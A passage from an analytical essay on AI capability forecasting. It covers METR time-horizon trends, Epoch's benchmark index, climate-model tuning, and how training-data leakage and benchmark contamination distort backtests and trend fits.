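| 2024 | 89 days | 209 hours | 3,600 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from about one month to nearly two years of full-time work. METR's interval for the middle doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 58 to 128 hours after one year. The one-year forecasts from the other two windows are outside that range. The interval includes uncertainty from the selection of tasks but not from the choice of starting year.

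The argument for a short window is that AI developers have changed their methods, so growth in 2019 is weak evidence about growth now. But a short window contains fewer AI models and gives more weight to the newest horizons, which are the least certain and the most likely to be too high. METR's author considers the long-run slope the more important result. He and his colleagues extended the original trend, which doubled every seven months, and predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, even a 196-day doubling time reaches 167 hours in early 2028, because recent AI models are well above the original trend line. Forecasters therefore have to choose a starting level as well as a slope.

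Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 to find out whether the company's progress had sped up. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3.

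The second range is a rare published example of a total interval beside a conditional one. If both are 95% intervals on a logarithmic scale and the errors are independent, the error METR added by judgement is nearly as large as the statistical error. METR widened the range partly because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and because growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. Readers have to take the wider range largely on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

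### Trajectories that agree about the past

A straight line on a logarithmic scale is itself an assumption. In an invented example, a forecaster has two years of horizons that fit a doubling time of four months. Two curves with a slight bend, one upwards and one downwards, fit almost as well:

| Date | Bends down | Straight | Bends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 9 min | 11 min | 14 min |
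| One year ago | 99 min | 90 min | 82 min |
| Now | 10 hours | 12 hours | 14 hours |
| In one year | 35 hours | 96 hours | 265 hours |
| In two years | 70 hours | 768 hours | 8,500 hours |

Over the two years of data, both bent curves stay within 20% of the straight one. The interval for a single horizon is about a factor of two either way, so the data can't determine which curve is right. Two years later, the bent curves differ by a factor of more than 100.

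An independent Bayesian reanalysis found that METR's real data do not settle this choice either. It fitted four trajectories to the results from version 1.1 of the suite. One had a constant doubling time, two accelerated and one levelled off. All four predicted success and failure about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067, but their forecasts differed greatly. The trajectory that levelled off almost never reached a one-month horizon. The reanalysis concluded that the forecaster's prior beliefs about the trajectory's shape determine the forecast.

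It also replaced METR's two separate fits with a single model, so that uncertainty about each horizon carried through to the trend. That model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

METR defends the exponential on its results page, noting that it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). Both alternatives differ greatly from an exponential, so six years of data could rule them out without ruling out a slight bend. When the reanalysis added the earlier AI models, its four trajectories still scored about equally well, though none closely followed the change of pace in 2024.

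METR argues against fitting a curve that levels off because growth shows no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is a good argument against estimating a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists. The total interval should still account for a possible ceiling, even though the forecaster can't fit one.

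Acceleration is just as hard to measure. METR's author notes that changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's simulator, the rate at which doublings get easier, can move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050. He says there is little data on that rate.

### When the test changes

All three trends in the table above go from a 12-hour horizon to more than 16 hours within three months, long before they differ enough for measurements to distinguish them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Checking the forecasts therefore requires a new test, which can change the trend.

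With METR's version 1.1, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new horizon is a slightly different quantity from the old one.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimates the size of the change. His paper is a preprint by a single author, so the numbers deserve some caution, but this calculation is simple. He took seven AI models with horizons under both versions and fitted a line to the logarithms:

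$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}}=a+b\,\log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

A slope b of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 reduces 165 days to 137, and 109 days (the old figure since 2024) to 90. These are close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89, so the change of test accounts for most of the apparent speed-up between the two versions.

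If the next version stretched the scale by the same amount again, a forecast of six more doublings would become a forecast of 7.2, and the forecast horizon would be 2.4 times as long even though the AI systems were the same. An interval calculated from only one version does not include this possible change. The sample of seven AI models is also small. Costa calculates that it gives an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

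Costa's wider audit covers 62 AI systems and the public measurements of them up to August 2026. A forecaster who wants to relate training compute to METR horizon can use only seven of these systems, all closed, because the others lack a published estimate of one or both. The companies with the most capable systems mostly no longer disclose compute. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record. He doesn't criticise METR for this, but he notes that these results aren't independent confirmations, because they come from one suite and share any error in its tasks. He chose the systems for his own analysis, so the percentages describe his sample and not the whole field.

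In November 2026, METR responded to the limits of version 1.1 with a paper by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* evaluated public AI models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on work that required judgement. The models also designed evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

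A trend on checkable tasks could last without carrying over to other work. In earlier comparisons between domains, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth rates differ too, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how they use AI in their own work. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, though that comparison covers only one company over a few months. If he is right, a forecast that is accurate for METR's tasks could still be wrong about the research that people want to predict.

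### Epoch's combined index

One way to avoid dependence on a single test is to combine many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch keeps up to date. They assume that AI model m scores on benchmark b according to

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C_m is the AI model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability. They fitted all of these at once to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. AI models that never took the same test become comparable through others that took both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

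On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best AI models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, the index would reach about 4.4 by October 2028. To make the forecast easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues convert it to a METR time horizon with a fitted formula, e^(3.69C − 4.58) minutes, where C is the index score. They forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

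The formula reproduces both ends of that interval if one adds three years of growth at 0.45 or 0.67 to the score of GPT-5 and counts a week as 168 hours. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about the slope of the trend and nothing else. It leaves out the scatter around the conversion formula, which Ho and colleagues fitted to AI models with much shorter horizons, and the chance that the trend bends. (The central rate gives about 8 weeks by the same arithmetic, so the published 17 may come from a different calculation.)

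Their own analysis contains evidence that the trend changed slope in April 2024, with a fitted growth rate of 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after. Both rates are outside the 95% interval for the growth rate of a single straight line. Similarly, METR's shortest and longest windows give forecasts outside the interval for the middle one. Growth at 0.35 units a year would give a horizon of about 150 hours in October 2028, while growth at 0.69 would give about 6,200 hours.

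The break may not be real. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data. The method detected a true doubling of speed within two or three months in realistic conditions, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. The break in the real data, a factor of 1.95, was slightly below their threshold for an acceleration.

They also ran a backtest by fitting a line to data up to September 2024. The line slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They had chosen that date as the hardest test for the method, so the small error is encouraging. But the backtest covered only one year, and the forecast to October 2028 covers three.

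Combining benchmarks reduces the influence of any one test, but it does not reduce errors that most of them share. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmarks lack realism and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single number also does not show specialisation. For example, Anthropic's models did better on coding than their index scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

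### Benchmark forecasts and their outcomes

In February 2025 Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made forecasts for January 2026, which readers can now compare with events. They first backtested six methods on 38 AI models and six benchmarks. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some converted this directly to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve, and others first predicted a general measure of capability. One such measure was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI models. The other was the first principal component, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between AI models. The typical errors for the best AI models, in percentage points, were:

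| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

They chose release date and Elo because both were public for nearly all leading AI models. The error of 9.5 points may understate the forecast's error, since they picked the method partly because it did well on these data. Some test periods were also only two months long, while the forecast covers eleven months.

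One forecast was that the best AI systems would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in January 2026. The actual scores were a little lower, and the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 was still among the best published results. The miss of about six points is within the typical error in the backtest, so the backtest was a fair guide to the forecast's error in this case.

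Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for AI models that use more computation to reason before answering. Developers widely adopted such models, but the forecast was still too high, so knowing about this omission didn't reveal the direction of the total error. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the S-shaped curve rises towards 100%, whereas faulty questions can keep the highest achievable score below that, as Ho and colleagues point out.

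The forecast for RE-Bench was an average score of 0.73 in January 2026, rising to 1, the level of human experts, around December 2026. The 95% interval for reaching that level ran from August 2025 to May 2033. METR's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that progress was at least as fast as forecast, but METR records only whether an attempt passes, so the two scales aren't directly comparable. The interval spanned nearly eight years because it came from a bootstrap of only a few data points. It didn't allow for a change in how developers train AI systems.

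Another trend forecast failed within months. Researchers had measured time horizons for tasks that AI models must complete without writing out their reasoning. From data up to April 2026, their median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon between 15 and 40 minutes, with an outer range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the bottom of the outer range is above the 2028 forecast, and the middle is near the 2030 forecast. The estimate is rough because GPT-6 Astra completes nearly all the tasks in the suite, which puts it at the limit of what the test can measure.

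## When a model is trained on the data it forecasts

Forecasters usually judge how wrong a model might be by how far it misses past data. If the model was trained on those data, the misses are too small, because training reduces them, and forecasters then underestimate the discrepancy term δ. This happens when an analyst fits a curve to a trend, when modellers tune a simulator to the historical record, and when a developer trains a language model on news of the events it will later "predict". It also happens when AI systems train on the test items used to measure their capability.

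### How a fit absorbs model error

In an invented example, the base-2 logarithm of some capability is t + 0.1t², so growth speeds up slightly. A forecaster observes it without noise at t = 0 to 6 and fits a straight line. Least squares gives 1.6t − 0.5:

| t | True value, in doublings | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
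| 3 | 3.9 | 4.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 9.1 | +0.5 |
| 9 (forecast) | 17.1 | 13.9 | +3.2 |

The line is off by at most half a doubling within the range of the data, but by 3.2 doublings, a factor of about nine, at t = 9.

The part of the truth that a line can't represent is 0.1t², which is already worth 3.6 doublings at t = 6. The fit hides most of it by raising the slope from 1 to 1.6 and lowering the starting level, because 0.1t² is close to 0.6t − 0.5 over this range. Measured by sums of squares, the fit absorbs 96% of the curvature. For any curve that is linear in its parameters, the residuals are

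$$e=(I-H)(\delta+\varepsilon),\qquad H=X(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}$$

where X has a row for each observation and a column for each parameter. The matrix H picks out whatever the curve can imitate, so the residuals contain only the rest of δ. (In the simple machine, the fitted efficiency absorbed most of the friction in the same way.)

A forecaster who estimates error from the residuals gets a standard deviation of 0.41 doublings. The usual prediction interval formula raises this to 0.64 at t = 9, but the true value is still five standard errors above the forecast.

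Noise would hide the pattern in the misses, as with the power law fitted without a floor. If each measurement scattered by half a doubling, the estimated curvature would have a standard error of 0.055, so the true value of 0.1 would be less than two standard errors from zero.

Withholding later data helps a good deal. A line fitted to t = 0 to 3 predicts 7.7 at t = 6, which is 1.9 doublings too low. That error is more than four times the residual standard deviation, and the prediction has the same lead time as the real forecast. It is still well below the real forecast's error of 3.2 doublings, because the real forecast uses a line fitted to a longer period. Such a line describes the trend at the middle of that period, which is further from the forecast date.

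Withholding data also helps less the more often the forecaster reuses the same withheld points. If the forecaster tries ten formulas and keeps the one that best predicts those points, they have become fitting data. A learned predictor, like Hu and colleagues' neural network, doesn't avoid the problem, because its intervals reflect only the kinds of error in its own training data.

### Tuning a simulator to the record

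A simulator's equations restrict what it can imitate, but tuning can still hide its errors. Climate modellers have a well-known example in aerosols, small particles from industry and other sources that mostly cool the climate by an uncertain amount. In a deliberately crude simulator,

$$\text{warming}=\lambda\,(G-A)$$

where G is the heating from greenhouse gases, A is the cooling from aerosols and λ is the warming per unit of net heating. Suppose G has been 2.5 so far and the observed warming is 1.0°C. A modeller who assumes weak aerosols (A = 0.5) needs λ = 0.5 to match the record, and one who assumes strong aerosols (A = 1.5) needs λ = 1.0. Both match it exactly. If G then rises to 6 and the aerosols stay the same, the first simulator gives 2.75°C of warming and the second gives 4.5°C. An estimate of δ from the historical misfit would be zero for both.

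Many climate scientists conclude that data used for tuning can't also count as evidence for a model, and call the practice double counting. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this is wrong, at least for anyone who reasons with Bayes' theorem. They compare two families of models, a linear one and a quadratic one:

$$L:\ y=\alpha t+\beta+\text{noise},\qquad Q:\ y=\alpha t^2+\beta+\text{noise}$$

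Both parameters can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each family has 16 members. The probability of the evidence E under the linear family is an average over its members, weighted by their prior probabilities:

$$\Pr(E\mid L)=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\Pr(E\mid L_{\alpha\beta})\,\Pr(L_{\alpha\beta}\mid L)$$

The same data support some members of a model family more than others, which is tuning, and support one family more than the other, which is confirmation, but neither step uses the data twice.

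An invented example shows how much the averaging matters. Suppose the observations are 1, 2 and 5 at t = 0, 1 and 2, with a noise standard deviation of 1 and equal priors. One member of the quadratic family fits perfectly, while the best linear member, 2t + 1, misses one point by 1. Comparing only these two members favours the quadratic family by 1.65 to 1, but comparing the family averages favours it by only 1.17 to 1, because nearly all the other quadratic members fit badly while several linear ones fit tolerably. Steele and Werndl's argument justifies comparing the averages. A modeller who tunes a simulator and then cites how well it fits is doing something closer to comparing the best members.

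Steele and Werndl also reconstruct a published case in which Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) used the same temperature records to compare climate models that included natural influences with models that had only human ones, and to narrow the range for aerosol cooling. All the best-fitting versions included the natural influences. Steele and Werndl see this as a legitimate use of one data set for both purposes.

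The philosopher John Worrall holds instead that data used to build a specific version of an accepted general theory support that version but not the theory itself. Steele and Werndl reply that a fully accepted theory cannot gain further support, but one still competing with others can, through a better average fit. Mathias Frisch's *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning* (2014) defends a weaker form of the scientists' position. It sets out conditions under which a successful prediction confirms a model more than fitting data it was built to fit.

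Steele and Werndl have since qualified their position. In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016), they accept that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, supports part of the case against double counting. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), they conclude that the verdict on double counting depends on which account of confirmation one adopts.

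Cross-validation is the most relevant of these for a forecaster because it estimates the size of prediction errors. The Bayesian argument is about whether the data favour one model over another. A tuned fit can be good evidence that one simulator is better than another but provide very little information about the size of δ for either.

Steele and Werndl do reject one kind of double counting. They imagine a detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an expensive earring found at the scene, then becomes more suspicious on noticing that the earring fits the theory. Similarly, the builders of a simulator may choose its equations because they reproduce the record, then cite that match as further support. In principle, the builders could assign the probabilities they would have held without knowing the record, but those are hard to determine.

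### What climate modellers disclose about tuning

Outsiders can tell whether a match to the historical record tested a model only if the modellers say what they tuned. In a survey of 23 climate modellers for a 2014 workshop, 35% rated the warming of the 20th century as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30% would not consider it at all. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) recommends that modelling groups document their tuning more systematically, and that anyone who analyses several models together take tuning into account.

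A post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2016) disputes a magazine's claim that modellers had fitted nearly every model precisely to the 20th-century record. In one large set of models, the simulated warming over the century ranged from 0.25 to 1.17°C, which is too wide a range for precise tuning. The post does accept some looser tuning. A group in Hamburg adjusted a model to avoid 7°C of warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which the post says was probably justified because other evidence rules out so high a value.

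Loose tuning can still make δ look too small. UKCP09 estimated δ from the differences between rival models. If every group discards versions that fit the record badly, the remaining models' simulations of the past will differ less than the modellers' real uncertainty would imply. Whether their projections of the future also differ too little depends on how closely those projections are related to the simulations of the past.

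The most convincing remedy is to test the model on data from after it was built. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared climate projections made since the 1970s with the temperatures that followed, which nobody could have used to tune the models. *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin 2019), written by one of the researchers, reports that the models did remarkably well after a correction for small errors in the assumed forcings (outside influences such as greenhouse gases). The same kind of correction would also help with AI forecasts, because it separates errors in a simulator's rules from errors in its assumed inputs, such as the growth of compute.

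This kind of test is slow, however, and it covers only the conditions that actually occurred.

### Language models that have read the answers

Some forecasters are language models. Researchers backtest them by asking for forecasts as of a past date and scoring the answers against what happened. If a model's training data already describes the outcome, which is a form of leakage, the backtest measures memory as well as forecasting skill.

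The standard safeguard is to compare a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which is the usual sign of leakage. This is probably because a model legitimately knows more about the period just after its cutoff than about later periods, as its knowledge becomes stale.

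They prove that no amount of backtest data can separate leakage from this effect. They measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). If a model's average score before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1. One can reasonably reject values above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, but that still allows an error up to two thirds larger than the measured one. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

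To describe how leaked information changes a forecast, Zhang and Stadie assume that it moves the honest probability some fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\text{honest}}+w\,Y,\qquad \text{reduction in Brier score}=b_0\,w(2-w)$$

Suppose a model without leaked information would give a 30% chance to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.49. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the score falls by three quarters, to about 0.12.

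The reduction is largest where b₀ is large, meaning where events would have surprised a forecaster who had not seen the outcomes, and those cases would have revealed model inadequacy. If leakage moves each numerical forecast halfway to the outcome, the errors in the backtest are half as large as they would be without leakage. An 80% interval built from those errors is half as wide as it should be, and if the errors are normal, its true coverage is 48%.

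### Measuring the leakage

To test these ideas, Zhang and Stadie gave two copies of an open language model extra training on 95 million tokens of text each, including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes and the other's had them removed. Both copies therefore gained the same recent knowledge apart from the outcomes.

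The copies did about equally well on questions whose outcomes never appeared in their training data. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents improved it by about 0.04, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the improvement was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the documents.

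They then tested two ways of measuring leakage without such copies. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff. Honest skill should change gradually over time, whereas memory of outcomes stops at that date. The second compares the model with another whose training data contain none of the outcomes. If both models' errors would have changed by the same amount without leakage, then

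$$\text{leakage}=\Delta_{\text{model}}-\Delta_{\text{clean model}}$$

where Δ is the increase in average error from questions before the cutoff to questions after it.

These methods found one clear case of leakage among leading models. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's after-the-fact forecasts with forecasts that older OpenAI models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. Tests of four leading models, including GPT-5.5, against models from other developers found no significant jump at the four models' own cutoffs. Those tests could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.11, so they could have missed smaller leaks.

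Even a clear jump can overstate the effect of contamination. In the experiment with two copies, the jump was 0.052, but the true average effect on the affected questions was 0.024. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no", which made it less accurate after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie therefore describe the GPT-5.5 result as a footprint of contamination and do not convert it into a corrected score.

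Dated cutoffs can't remove every leak, because the questions themselves contain information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Researchers who write questions from later news will rarely ask about its results for the following year, though a forecaster at the time could well have faced such questions. A question about a company's results therefore hints that the company survived. Date-limited search tools also leak. One search result in the paper is an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

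### Forecasting scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a subject closer to capability forecasting. Its test suite, CUSP, contains 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. A language model turned the abstracts describing these advances into 17,429 questions, leaving out new names that would give the answer away. The questions ask whether an advance will happen by a certain date, which method will achieve it, how one might achieve it, and when it will appear.

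Six models did well at picking the right method from four options but were close to chance on whether an advance would happen. Four of them had questions on both sides of their training cutoffs (the percentages for "before" follow from the published changes):

| Model | Will it happen? Before and after cutoff | Which method? Before and after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3%, 49.1% | 83.0%, 79.2% |
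| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.5%, 52.6% | 76.2%, 69.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 48.8%, 48.0% | 61.9%, 58.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6%, 52.6% | 49.7%, 46.6% |

Leakage can hardly have helped on the first type of question, since the models performed at chance even for advances that their training data could have described. The drop of three to six points on the second type could come from leakage, fresher knowledge or harder questions. A small drop is not strong evidence against leakage because, as Zhang and Stadie note, other researchers found no decline after the cutoff on questions written or reworded by a language model, even when the tested model had seen the source.

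A second experiment gives some idea of how much leaked answers could raise scores. On a sample of 500 advances, Wu and colleagues compared models with no search tool, models with search limited to material from before their cutoff, and models with unrestricted search. They scored predicted dates by e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so a perfect date scores 1 and an error of six months scores 0.55. For advances after the cutoff, the restricted search improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.07. Unrestricted search, which included reports of the advance itself, added another 0.44. In a backtest with an imperfect date filter, part of that second gain could be mistaken for skill.

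Wu and colleagues also found that every model tended to predict advances too late, with median errors from 4 months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. The models may well be too cautious, but even a perfect forecaster's predictions would look late on CUSP because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose each of many advances is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 36 months, and a forecaster correctly gives a median of 18 months for each. If researchers include only the advances that arrive in the first 12 months, the average arrival time will be six months, and the forecaster will appear to be a year too late.

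When people and GPT-4o were given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, against 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the participants answered after many of the advances had been published. Wu and colleagues asked them to skip any they recognised, but acknowledge that some familiarity may remain, so leakage may have affected the human score too.

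Forecasts registered before the outcome avoid both leakage and selection by outcome. Wu and colleagues added a "time capsule" of questions that nobody could yet answer. In one, models were given a best score of 79.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, as of April 2026 and had to predict when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This result supports the finding that models predict dates that are too late, without the selection effect, but it comes from a single question.

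### Test items in the training data

In the cases so far, the forecasting model had been trained on the outcomes. A capability trend can also be misleading because the AI systems it covers were trained on the test. Even a perfect fit to their scores would then describe a mixture of capability and memorization.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A system passes if its code change satisfies tests that it can't see. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had created this version of the benchmark, and its safety framework includes forecasting progress in such capabilities.

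The auditors chose 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention. The remaining faulty problems had other faults. If nobody could solve those 82 problems honestly, the highest honest score on the whole benchmark would be about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% for January 2026, which is above that ceiling.

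OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI did not estimate what share of the 500 problems each model remembered, so the audit shows that contamination occurred but not how much it affected the scores.

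The two faults make each other worse. In one problem, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. An equally skilled programmer without that memory would probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about the size of the six-month gain in the best score. The match may be a coincidence, but gains near the ceiling are more likely to come from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

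Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which researchers inserted test questions into a model's training data. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points and 256 copies by about 40. Zhang and Stadie also examined LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with known release dates. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9.0 points relative to newer models at its own training cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff. Neither model showed a significant change at any other model's cutoff.

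The effect on a trend depends on whether contamination is growing. In an invented example, an AI system always solves the problems it has memorised, and its honest success rate on the others rises by 10 points with each release:

| Release | Honest score | 20% memorised in every release | Memorised share rises by 10 points per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 55% |
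| 3 | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 70% | 76% | 79% |
| 5 | 80% | 84% | 88% |

Constant contamination raises scores but makes progress look slower, because memorization adds less as the model's real skill improves. Growing contamination makes progress look faster. A line fitted to the first four scores in the last column has a slope of 13 points per release and misses none of them by more than one point. It predicts 93% for the fifth release, when the score without contamination is 80%. As with the curved trend, the residuals show almost none of the error.

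Developers can reduce this error by using tasks that have never been public. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no complete memorised fix, and it favours privately written tests for the future. But METR's comparison of public and private tasks showed that a large gap between the two need not mean contamination. Private tasks can have faulty tests too, and outsiders can't inspect them. Developers can still train on tasks similar to the private ones, which may raise scores more than it raises performance on ordinary work.

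Problems with release dates are useful because anyone can check the dates. But a forecaster who scores each system only on problems newer than its training data has to compare systems on different problems. If the newer problems are harder, the estimated trend will be slower than the true one.

### Changes after the last observation

Suppose the curve has passed a backtest, the simulator's builders have disclosed their tuning, and the scores come from private tasks. Even with all these remedies, all the evidence still comes from before the forecast date. Steele and Werndl explain that if two hypotheses agree about the past and differ only about the future, every past observation is equally probable under both. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so past data can't favor either hypothesis, even if the data weren't used for fitting.

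In the first invented example, the true curve might continue as t + 0.1t² and reach 17.1 doublings at t = 9, or growth might slow to one doubling per unit of time after t = 6 and reach 12.6. The forecaster's line gives 13.9, and adding the 1.9 doublings by which the backtest fell short raises this to 15.8. This correction brings the forecast much closer to the true value if growth keeps accelerating. If growth slows, it makes the forecast 3.2 doublings too high instead of 1.3.

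Steele and Werndl also consider what happens when a modeller suspects that none of the available hypotheses is right. They add a catch-all, C, for everything nobody has specified. The support that the evidence gives to a model M, with N as the only specified rival, is then

$$\frac{\Pr(E\mid M)}{\Pr(E\mid N)\Pr(N\mid \text{not }M)+\Pr(E\mid C)\Pr(C\mid \text{not }M)}$$

Nobody can calculate the probability of the evidence under the catch-all, because nobody has stated the hypotheses it contains. Some climate scientists think they know enough to estimate it roughly, while others think the catch-all is so large and vague that confidence in any model of the distant future can't increase. A prior on δ beyond the data is a similar rough estimate, since it assigns the catch-all a size without specifying its contents.

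Registering forecasts in advance can quickly reveal a change of regime, though it doesn't predict one either. At t = 7 the accelerating curve reaches 11.9 doublings and the slower one 10.6. If measurements scatter by half a doubling, a single new observation would be fairly good evidence for one curve or the other. Registration also prevents the forecaster from claiming afterwards to have expected the slowdown.

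Registering forecasts in advance doesn't prevent readers from choosing among forecasters by their results. If 20 people register forecasts and each has a 10% chance of being right by luck, independently of the others, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be right. Trusting a forecaster's next forecast because the last one was right would be another way of fitting a model to past data.

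## Writing a capability forecast that states its model error

Past data can't determine the size of δ after the last observation, but the forecaster still has to publish something. Parker and Risbey, in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, set two requirements for a report of uncertainty. It should be faithful, meaning it matches what the forecaster believes, and complete, meaning it covers every significant source of uncertainty and uses all the relevant evidence. A forecaster who publishes a fitted curve's interval while privately expecting larger errors meets neither requirement.

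### One forecast in five forms

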